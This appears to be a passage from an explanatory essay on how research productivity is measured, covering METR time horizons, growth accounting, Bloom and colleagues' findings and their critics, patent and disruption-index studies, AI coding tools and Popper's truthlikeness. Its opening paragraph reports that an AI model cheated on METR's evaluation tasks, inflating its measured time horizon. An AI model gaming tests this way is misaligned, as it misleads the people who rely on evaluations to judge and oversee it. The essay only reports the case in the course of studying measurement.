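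The second case concerns cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon.

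The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the June figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Hours have a true zero and equal intervals, so time horizons avoid the problems with the units of IQ and the ECI. But researchers must still decide what should count as completing a task.

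## How do economists put a number on research productivity?

METR can state its results in hours, but nobody has a unit for ideas, so economists who want to know whether research is becoming less productive measure the effects of ideas instead. They usually take the growth in what an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment, and divide it by the amount of research.

### What the inputs don't explain

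Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, while its capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) grows by 4% and its hours of work by 1%. A third of national income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Economists use these shares as weights:

growth explained by inputs = (1/3 × 4%) + (2/3 × 1%) = 2%

The remaining 1% is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. The weights rest on the assumption that companies pay for each input according to what one more unit of it adds to output. If an extra unit of capital adds more than its owners receive, and its weight should therefore be a half, labour and capital account for 2.5% and TFP growth falls to 0.5%.

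Robert Solow developed this calculation in the 1950s. In the usual version of his model, output is A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is TFP. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, just as adding an identical car factory and workforce would double the number of cars. Doubling capital alone adds less, because someone has to operate the new machines. As a country accumulates equipment, maintaining it eventually uses up whatever the latest machines add, so only a rising A can keep raising output per worker.

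Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes Solow's results in his essay *Draft for comment*. Between 1909 and 1949, American output per worker more than doubled, while capital per worker rose by only about 30%. With a capital share of one third, that much extra capital would raise output per worker by about 9%. Solow attributed 12.5% of the increase in output per worker to capital and 87.5% to technical factors.

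Solow calculated A, his measure of technical change, by subtraction, so it also includes better management, a more educated workforce and any errors in the figures for output, capital and labour. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large residual in 1956, called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

### Why Romer put ideas at the centre

Solow's model didn't explain where A comes from. Paul Romer's 1990 explanation, which later won him a Nobel prize, relied on a difference between ideas and objects. If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can, but any number of bakers can use the same recipe at once, so economists call ideas nonrival. When a population doubles, each person has half as much land, but everyone can still use every recipe.

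In Solow's equation, doubling capital and labour doubles output. If A represents ideas, doubling them as well quadruples output. Companies have a reason to pay for research because a patent can stop competitors from using an idea for some years. Romer's argument explains how living standards can keep rising while the population grows, but it doesn't show that the residual Solow measured consists of ideas.

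Romer assumed that A's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people doing research, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate forever, and doubling the number doubles the rate. He made this assumption partly because it simplified the mathematics, and admitted that unending exponential growth was closer to an assumption of the model than a result.

Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the assumption didn't fit the twentieth century. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by 1987. If Romer's formula had been right, growth would have become about five times as fast, and nothing like that happened.

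### Growth divided by researchers

Jones and three other economists later turned this objection into a measurement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. If 1,000 researchers once sustained growth of 2% a year and the same growth now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

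Economists calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. For that wage, they use the average income of American men with a university degree. If the wage is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million has 100 effective researchers, regardless of how it divides the money between staff and equipment. This method gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

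Pay may be a poor guide to talent, though. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) points out that Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was only 22% more than the average for male graduates. If the most gifted engineers have since left chip-making for software, spending on chip research could overstate how much research effort has grown.

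Bloom and colleagues applied the definition to the whole American economy, to three areas of technology and to individual companies. The table shows some of their results.

| Measure of progress | Period | Effective research | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s to 2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
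| Corn yields (with research on crop protection) | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 |
| Cotton yields (with research on crop protection) | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 |
| Years of life saved from cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | × 14 | ÷ 4.8 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | × 24 | ÷ 25 |
| Company sales (469 firms) | Three decades | × 3.8 | ÷ 9.2 |

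Computer chips are the best-known example from Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, which corresponds to continuous growth of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues assume that this rate stayed the same from 1971 to 2014, so the whole fall in research productivity, about 7% a year, comes from the increase in research. Their estimate of an 18-fold fall is imprecise because chipmakers also do other research. Their estimates for the industry as a whole ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of that other research they counted.

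In the American economy, research effort increased by a factor of 23, while growth in total factor productivity slowed by a factor of less than two. Research productivity therefore fell, halving every 13 years on average, so the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. The estimate counts spending on software, music, books and films as well as research and development, and leaves out research in other countries.

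Economists need both the case studies and the national figures. If the number of products in an economy grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has the same number of researchers as before. The national figures could then show a decline even though research on each product is as productive as ever, but the case studies count against this explanation. Research on any one product may also run into diminishing returns while the economy keeps growing through new products, as it did when it moved from steam power to electricity and then to semiconductors. The national figures count against this second possibility because they would include growth from new products.

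The company figures are weaker evidence. Bloom and colleagues use sales growth as a sign of new ideas, and their main analysis leaves out decades in which a company's sales fell. A fast-growing company usually slows down as it gets larger, even if its researchers are as inventive as before. Its measured research productivity would then fall for reasons that have little to do with ideas.

### A percentage or a number of transistors

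These results depend heavily on the unit of progress. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for 43 years, it rises about 3 million-fold. The number that engineers add each year rises by the same factor, because each year's addition is a constant percentage of a growing total. With 18 times as many researchers, percentage growth per researcher has fallen 18-fold, while the number of transistors added per researcher has risen about 165,000-fold. Guzey and colleagues use the transistor counts of actual chips, which grew somewhat more slowly, and get a 64,197-fold rise.

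Both calculations use the same chips and the same researchers, but there is no rule for converting transistors into ideas. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, each researcher is finding fewer ideas than before, whereas if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher is finding far more. The transistor counts themselves are on a ratio scale, so they can be meaningfully averaged and divided.

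Economists have a good physical reason to prefer percentages when measuring progress in chips. A technique that shrinks the area of every transistor by 5% makes room for about 5% more of them, whether the chip had a thousand before or a billion. An engineer who discovered such a technique in 2014 achieved about as much as one who discovered it in 1971, even though the 2014 discovery added far more transistors.

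Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements because economists who study growth commonly do so, and patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with this. Percentages also suit their question, which is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, as Romer assumed. They call this "just a convenient definition" and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

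The choice is less obvious for crops. Guzey and colleagues imagine a wheat field that yields 100 bushels an acre in 1970, with yields growing by 3% a year. Growth slows steadily to 2% by 2010, and the number of researchers never changes. In percentage terms, research productivity has fallen by a third. But yields were rising by 3 bushels a year at the start and 5.4 at the end, so research productivity measured in bushels has risen by 80%. Bushels would be the better unit if adding one took as good an idea in 2010 as in 1970, which might be true if, for example, larger crops attract more pests.

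For medicine, Bloom and colleagues switch from percentages to years of life saved, because American life expectancy has risen linearly since 1950, by 1.8 years a decade. They divide the years saved by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on a disease. This treats publications as research effort, though others count them as research output. For new drugs, they count approvals, which have shown little trend.

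Guzey and colleagues object that this makes the result almost inevitable. If economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, the output of ideas is steady by definition, and any increase in researchers will look like a fall in productivity. When Guzey and colleagues recalculated the medical results with other units, research productivity fell 1.9-fold when measured by percentage growth in life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold under a logarithmic formula in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before.

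The pace of progress can affect the conclusions, although critics say it can't. Years of life saved from cancer peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s. As a result, research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s before it declined. For cotton, the method produces an increase over a whole period. But the objection does apply to chips, where Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate.

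In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They argue that this doesn't matter for their main claim, because growth rates have been stable or falling while research effort has risen greatly. If some fields have grown only linearly, that strengthens the claim, since exponential growth would have been even harder. They also ask whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

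Guzey and colleagues show that four assumptions could turn the 18-fold increase in chip researchers into a fall by half, but they call a constant number of researchers extremely unlikely. The assumptions are that most of the companies' research had nothing to do with semiconductors, that half of the rest had nothing to do with Moore's law, that the average researcher became a quarter as productive because the best people left, and that ageing companies became half as good at using ideas. The last two would be real declines in what a researcher achieves, but not evidence that ideas are harder to find.

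The reply is convincing about exponential growth, but it doesn't justify a broader claim that Bloom and colleagues have also made about ideas in the ordinary sense. They wrote in a magazine article for managers, quoted by Guzey and colleagues, that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find". Their data can't show this without a way of counting such ideas.

Units also affect comparisons between fields. Research productivity for chips fell by about 7% a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35%, so research productivity fell by 0.2% for each 1% of progress. For the whole economy, it fell by about 5% a year while total factor productivity grew by about 1.5%, or more than 3% for each 1% of progress. Bloom and colleagues infer that diminishing returns are much weaker in chips, and that research productivity there has fallen quickly because research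 has expanded so quickly. But if we measured progress by how narrow a transistor is instead of how many fit on a chip, progress would be half as fast, because halving the width makes room for four times as many. The figure for chips would then be 0.4% instead of 0.2%. No common unit makes 1% of progress in chips equal to 1% in the whole economy.

### What constant productivity would have meant

Crawford says the definition confused him at first, and he illustrates it with a sales team. A company has five salespeople who each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has ten, who also sell $1 million each, so its sales have doubled. If sales were already doubling every year, the growth rate is still 100%, but it is now divided by twice as many salespeople. By the economists' definition, sales productivity has halved, although each person sells as much as before. The definition makes sense only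 as a test of whether a team of fixed size could keep growth at 100%.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Crawford quotes, calculates that if research productivity had stayed constant since 1930, economic growth would now be about 50% a year, because growth was about 2% then and the number of researchers has since risen about 25-fold. At that rate, someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. Nobody expected this, so the fall in research productivity is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong with science. Romer said in 2018 that he thought Jones was right about diminishing returns.

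Alexander's argument makes a large fall in research productivity unsurprising but doesn't explain it. Scientists may have already made the easiest discoveries, or need longer training to reach the frontier of their field, or work in worse institutions. Dividing growth by research spending can't distinguish these explanations.

Crawford adds that growth doesn't have to slow when ideas get harder to find. In Jones's preferred model, growth stays constant as long as research effort rises fast enough to compensate. A growing economy can fund the extra researchers by spending a constant share of its income on research. Better tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes, may also make researchers more effective. In the long run, though, the number of researchers can't keep rising if the population doesn't.

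He also describes research productivity as a residual, like TFP. Economists calculate it by dividing one number by another, and it need not correspond to anything that happens in a laboratory. An invention raises TFP only after companies adopt it, so a slowdown anywhere between the laboratory and the market would look like a fall in research productivity.

### Is TFP a measure of ideas?

If TFP measured the stock of useful ideas, it should hardly ever fall, because societies rarely forget how to make things. Yet Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. In the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields by 16%, and life expectancy by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real output per person doubled.

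TFP depends on more than what people know how to do. It can fall because customers stop buying, because bad rules keep workers in the wrong companies, or because new technology spreads slowly. In a recession, a factory may keep most of its machines and staff while making fewer cars. Its measured inputs barely change and its output drops, so its TFP falls even though its staff still know how to make cars. Bloom and colleagues use averages over a decade, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a slump can last for much of a decade.

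*Technology and Productivity*, a critique from the Levy Economics Institute, makes a similar argument about the recent slowdown in TFP growth, which has affected all the developed market economies. It attributes the slowdown to austerity policies that slowed economic growth, not to weaker technology, and adds that some other indicators suggest technological progress is at least as strong as in earlier decades.

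Another objection in the critique is that the contributions of labour, capital and technology may be impossible to separate, because they depend on one another in production. A combine harvester incorporates decades of research, but a farm gains nothing from it until the farm buys the machine and someone drives it. Asking how much of the extra grain came from the research is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. Growth accounting partly avoids this problem by dividing up growth rather than total output. If a field's length grows by 1% and its width by 2%, its area grows by about 3%, with about a third of that growth due to length and two-thirds to width. But this is less helpful if one change causes the other. Better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more machines, so some of the growth that Solow attributed to capital may also have come from ideas.

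### Free goods and the price of light

TFP can also miss progress that the output figures leave out. A product that people use for free adds little to measured output, however much they value it. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, which has over 60 times as many articles as Encyclopaedia Britannica had but almost no revenue. Sales of Britannica counted towards national output, so measured output fell when readers switched to Wikipedia.

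Even for goods that people pay for, measured growth depends on how statisticians account for quality. To calculate growth in real output, they divide spending by a price index, which tracks the cost of a set of goods. Suppose a household keeps spending $100 a year on lamps, and new lamps give twice as much light for the same price. Real output doubles if the index is based on the price of light, but doesn't change if it is based on the price of a lamp.

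In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself, from ancient oil lamps to fluorescent bulbs. He concluded that conventional price indices had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand since 1800, or about 3.6% a year. Few products have improved as much as lighting, so the error for the whole economy must be much smaller. But TFP growth is a residual, so even a small error in measured inflation can change it substantially. In the first example, if statisticians overstated inflation by half a percentage point, true output growth would be 3.5% instead of 3%, and TFP growth would be 1.5% instead of 1%.

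### Adding up capital

Economists measure capital with a composite index because lathes, warehouses and computers have no common physical unit. They add these up by value, and the relative values can change even when the equipment doesn't. Suppose a warehouse earns $100 a year forever and a machine earns $1,050 next year and then wears out. At an interest rate of 5%, the warehouse is worth $2,000 and the machine $1,000, so the warehouse counts as twice as much capital. At 10%, they are worth $1,000 and about $955, so they count almost equally. Statisticians reduce this problem by adding up past investment at constant prices and subtracting wear, but they still need prices to weight one kind of equipment against another.

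Another objection starts from the way national accounts are constructed. All the income from production goes either to workers or to the owners of capital, so the value of output always equals wages plus profits. Rewriting this in terms of growth, with the same weights as before, gives:

TFP growth = 2/3 × growth in hourly wages + 1/3 × growth in the return on each unit of capital

In the first example, if wages rose by 2% and the return on capital fell by 1%, TFP growth would still be 1%. The equation follows from bookkeeping and would hold even if the economy had nothing like Solow's production function. A close fit between Solow's equation and the national accounts may therefore only reflect that bookkeeping, so it isn't good evidence that the economy works as he assumed.

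Defenders of growth accounting can accept the identity. If companies compete and pay workers what they add to output, rising wages with unchanged returns on capital mean that the economy has become more productive. But the weights were justified by this same assumption, so economists need evidence for it from outside the accounts.

None of these errors seems large enough to make Romer's original assumption true. Suppose true TFP growth was 1.5% a year in the 1930s and has since risen to 4.5%, and official statistics missed the whole increase. Research effort rose 23-fold over the period, so research productivity would still have fallen almost 8-fold. For research productivity to have stayed constant, TFP would have to be growing by about 35% a year. So the evidence that growth hasn't kept pace with research effort is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure, such as 41, for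 how much harder ideas have become to find.

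## Does the answer change when research output is measured differently?

Growth per researcher can fall for reasons outside research, so other studies measure research output more directly, by counting patents, crop varieties, citations or discoveries. Not all of them find a decline, partly because they count different things.

### Patents per research dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, ask separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They use patents to represent ideas, and match them to Census Bureau records of American private employers since 1977. In their data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same mismatch that Bloom and colleagues found.

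Patents per research dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. But publicly traded companies, which a lot of earlier research relied on, ended the period with fewer patents per dollar than they started with. They also became less representative, as their share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%.

Patents differ greatly in importance, so Fort and colleagues also count breakthroughs, using a method developed by Bryan Kelly and colleagues. A computer compares the wording of each patent with patents from the five years before and the five years after. A patent scores highly if it is unlike the earlier ones but similar to the later ones, which suggests that it introduced something other inventors took up. For example, if the score is similarity to later patents divided by similarity to earlier ones, a patent with a similarity of 0.4 to later patents and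 0.1 to earlier ones scores 4, while one with 0.4 for both scores 1. The top 5% of patents since 1836 count as breakthroughs. An essay in Asterisk lists the telephone, the typewriter and frozen foods among them.

Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but were still above their 1977 level when the series ended in 2011. However, the method subtracts each year's average from the patents' scores before ranking them, so if every patent in a year became less original by the same amount, the number of breakthroughs wouldn't change.

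The usual objection to patent counts is that companies may have become more willing to patent their inventions. If they patented 40% of them in 1977 and 60% now, patents per dollar would rise by half even if the number of inventions stayed the same. Companies can also keep inventions secret, or file patents mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened, but it got stronger. In the late 1970s, a company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. This is reasonable evidence that patents haven't become worthless, but a patent can also raise a company's sales without adding to knowledge, by keeping rivals out of the market.

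Fort and colleagues' results are less uniform than their paper's title suggests. They estimated how patenting within companies changed over time after allowing for research inputs, using 18 combinations of measures. Only two showed a clear long-term decline, but one of those used the most familiar measures, ordinary patents and research spending. They acknowledge that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain.

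Even if patents count ideas perfectly, these findings and those of Bloom and colleagues could both be true of the same laboratories. Fort and colleagues mainly measure ideas per researcher, while Bloom and colleagues measure growth per researcher. As with Crawford's sales team, each researcher could find as many ideas as before while percentage growth per researcher falls.

Other studies of inventors and companies also find no general decline. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, use patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and find that the productivity of research workers rose by about 1% a year. They argue that researchers are short of equipment rather than ideas. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) quotes a study of American manufacturers in which the returns to research rose sharply, but new technology also became obsolete faster.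 Faster obsolescence could help explain why research that pays off for individual companies doesn't speed up growth across the economy, since some of each company's gains replace a rival's.

The Asterisk essay argues instead that the problem is in markets, where innovative companies now find it harder to take customers from less productive ones. It notes that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which fits this argument but would also fit a decline in the quality of patents.

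### Research that pays off decades later

Dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers assumes that research raises growth immediately. Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that this assumption is badly wrong for agriculture. Breeders can take years to develop a new wheat variety, and farmers take more years to adopt it. Eventually pests adapt to it or a better variety replaces it.

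Alston and Pardey therefore treat research as an addition to a stock of knowledge:

TFP = b × Kᶜ

Here K is the stock of knowledge, calculated as a weighted sum of past research spending, and b and c are constants. In the two models most commonly used for agriculture, the weight on a year's spending starts at zero, rises to a peak, and falls back to zero after 35 or 50 years.

In this model, a constant research budget eventually produces no growth, because new knowledge only replaces what has become obsolete, and K and productivity stay the same. Growth requires research spending to keep rising. If spending rises by 5% a year and c is 0.3, the stock of knowledge also grows by 5% a year, and productivity grows by about 1.5%. Bloom and colleagues would divide that 1.5% by a growing number of researchers and conclude that research productivity was halving every 14 years, even though each dollar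 of research still adds the same amount to the stock of knowledge.

This is a good argument against blaming researchers for the decline, but it doesn't make growth easier to sustain. When c is less than 1, each addition to the stock raises productivity by a smaller percentage than the last. The model places the diminishing returns in the effect of knowledge on farming instead of in its production, and a constant research effort still can't produce constant exponential growth. Alston and Pardey accept this. Their calculation for the whole American economy shows growth per unit of research falling 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the figure from Bloom and colleagues. They say they would have "much less quarrel" with a paper that claimed only that exponential growth was getting harder to achieve.

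The data for agriculture support long lags, though not decisively. The estimated stock of knowledge follows agricultural productivity much more closely than annual research spending does. When fitted to the same data, the model in which research affects productivity immediately implausibly implied that more research lowers productivity. But several models with very different lags fitted about equally well, so Alston and Pardey chose between them using what they knew about how long technologies take to develop and spread.

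Alston and Pardey also counted wheat varieties directly. American farmers adopted about four new varieties a year in the 1920s, between 20 and 30 a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat breeders stayed at around 200 from 1970 onwards, so varieties per breeder rose substantially. When they divided new varieties by the stock of past research, the ratio fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and began to rise around 2000.

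But more varieties don't necessarily mean more progress. Wheat yields rose by a roughly constant amount each year, so their percentage growth slowed. Alston and Pardey explain that breeders have to keep producing new varieties just to stop evolving pests and changes in climate from reducing yields. The average variety in the fields was 36 years old in 1919 and nine in 2019. If varieties lose their value faster than they used to, breeders could be producing more of them while making less progress on yields.

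### The disruption index

Scientific papers rarely have a market value, so researchers often judge them by how other scientists cite them. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning less likely to replace the work they built on. They reasoned that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite the paper but not its references.

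They scored each paper using the citations it received in its first five years:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) gives an example with three later papers. Two cite only the original paper, and the third cites both the original paper and one of that paper's references, so the disruption index is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. If three more papers cited only the original paper's references, the index would fall to 1/6, or 0.17. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

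Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happened mainly because databases got better. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose 10% of papers from 1950 have no recorded references but only 2% of papers from 2000 do, and all other papers average zero. The average score would then fall from 0.10 to 0.02 even if science hadn't changed.

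A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from some of the original graphs, although the calculations included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller. They also examined 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have some.

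Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, admit the plotting error but defend the result. They note that Holst and colleagues sampled papers from a different database, which also contained editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in the database used for the original study, and 45 of those had correctly recorded references. After excluding every work with no recorded references, Park and colleagues still found that the average paper's disruption ranking fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

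Park and colleagues also repeated their statistical analysis of the original data with an adjustment for missing references. The estimated fall was 0.082, which they consider large because it would move a middle-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. But such a small change in score shifts a paper's rank that far because most scores are bunched closely together. The fall is much smaller than the original declines of 0.36 and 0.48, although the analysis also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite. They stress that the decline is statistically significant, but even a tiny decline would be in a sample of over 22 million papers.

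Missing references therefore probably explain some of the original decline, but the drop in rankings is good evidence that they don't explain all of it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of these studies don't use citations. One analyzed the text of American patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found increases, for example in AI research after 2014. A fault in the databases alone probably wouldn't produce such different trends. But Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this review, and many of the studies share the same data and index, so the 105 results aren't all independent.

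Larrègue and Gingras make the more basic objection that a real change in the index may not be a change in science. They examined country data from a 2026 study that used the index to argue that older scientists are less disruptive. Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of disruptive papers, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems may simply cite differently, perhaps replacing international references with local ones.

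A measure that fails across countries could still work over time, but only if a given score means the same thing in each period. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and apply it to IQ tests. There are reasons to doubt that the index meets it. If papers list more references than they used to, a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of the same references, and the index will fall even if the research is just as original. Park and colleagues adjust for changes like this, but an adjustment can't show that citing a paper without its references means the paper has replaced them.

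### Asking scientists

For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists for their opinions instead of counting citations. They showed researchers at leading universities pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. They then scored each decade by how often its discoveries beat those of other decades. In physics, the early twentieth century scored highest, and scores then declined. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did slightly better than earlier ones, but the improvement was small compared with the growth in funding and the number of scientists.

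This survey measures importance more directly than patents or citations do, and it doesn't require a unit of importance because scientists only compare two discoveries at a time. But the answers are only ordinal. If discoveries from one decade win 60% of their comparisons, they could be slightly more important than the others or vastly more important. A count of wins also doesn't measure the total progress in a decade, so dividing it by the number of scientists wouldn't give a meaningful rate.

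Using Nobel prizes creates other problems. The number of prizes is roughly fixed, so the survey can't show an increase in the number of important discoveries except through the quality of those that win. There are no Nobel prizes for computer science or most of mathematics. The committees often wait decades before rewarding a discovery, so too few discoveries made after 1990 had won for Collison and Nielsen to include them. Physicists may also favour early quantum mechanics because they all studied it as students and because so much later work depends on it, whereas a discovery from 1985 has had less time to be built on.

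### Totals, averages and unfinished work

Collison and Nielsen's conclusion is about how much science achieves for its cost, which can fall while total progress rises. In *Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?* (2019), Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood survey many measures and conclude that progress has slowed, but they treat the productivity of each scientist and the progress of science as a whole as separate questions. If a field goes from 1,000 scientists making 10 important discoveries a year to 10,000 making 20, each scientist is a fifth as productive, but the field is advancing twice as fast.

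In one study of 41 million papers listed by Wu and colleagues, the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This could mean that science produces as many breakthroughs as ever, along with far more routine work. A patient waiting for a treatment would care about the number of breakthroughs, but a government deciding whether to hire another thousand scientists needs to know what they would add, which neither a total nor an average shows. Extra scientists might achieve less than the average if the best people already work in research.

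Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, argue that scientific progress hasn't kept pace with the growth in papers. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they warn that using AI to write papers faster could be like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth. If progress is held back by scientists' limited time to read and understand one another's work, more papers could make the problem worse. Their argument depends on what limits progress, which can't be determined by counting papers.

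Software provides a clearer example, because researchers can observe several stages of the same work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from automatic code completion to agents that carry out whole tasks on their own. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting all of them.

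| What the researchers counted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | × 17.3 |
| Files changed | × 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | × 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | × 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | × 1.5 |
| Releases | × 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages of software development that still depend on people. If writing code takes half of a team's time and reviewing it takes the other half, a tool that writes code instantly can at most double what the team finishes. In the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps generally rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

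These figures range from a 17-fold increase to no increase, and any of them could be called the effect of AI on productivity. Releases and use are closer to what customers want, but they are still imperfect measures. Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings, and their data exclude programs that companies write for their own use. Useful apps may also take longer than three months to attract users. The same problem arises in science, where the value of a discovery may take decades to become clear, and an early count of papers or patents could overstate or understate it.

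### A disagreement about facts or about output?

The economist Matt Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* finds considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. Constant research effort doesn't produce constant percentage growth on the measures Bloom and colleagues used. Alston and Pardey found the same pattern in their own calculations, and Fort and colleagues found it in company records.

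Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as research output. Over time, a wheat-breeding programme could produce more varieties per scientist but less percentage growth in yields per scientist, and both calculations could be correct. Someone who says that its research productivity is falling needs to say which measure they mean. One blogger had argued that something other than finding ideas was getting harder. In *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, he concedes that he had shown only that something was getting harder, without being sure what.

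Better data could settle the factual disputes. Researchers could check the original reference lists of papers from each decade to see how much of the decline in disruption comes from missing records. They could also ask companies what share of their inventions they patent, and measure how long more technologies take to get from the laboratory to the market. These studies would make each measure more accurate, but they couldn't show how many patents or wheat varieties are worth as much as one Nobel-winning discovery.

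## Does scientific knowledge come in amounts that can be compared?

Patents, wheat varieties and citations are indirect signs of what people want from research, and philosophers of science have tried to define that directly. *Scientific Progress* (2002), a survey by the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a count of publications can't define progress because a paper's contribution depends on its content and on what scientists already knew. A heavily cited paper may also have moved its field in the wrong direction.

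Philosophers disagree about what counts as scientific progress. The main candidates are getting closer to the truth, solving more problems, accumulating knowledge and increasing understanding. Each might let us rank theories from worse to better. Each might also let us say that one advance is larger than another, though that requires more than a ranking.

### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

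Scientists have usually replaced false theories with other theories that also turned out to be false. These replacements can be progress only if some false theories are better than others. Some errors are clearly smaller than others. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion". The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to make similar comparisons in physics. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes his example of Einstein, who could regard his own theory of gravity as false but still a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

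In the 1960s Popper proposed a definition based on a theory's consequences, meaning every statement that follows from it. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if it meets three conditions:

- Every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A.
- Every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B.
- A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

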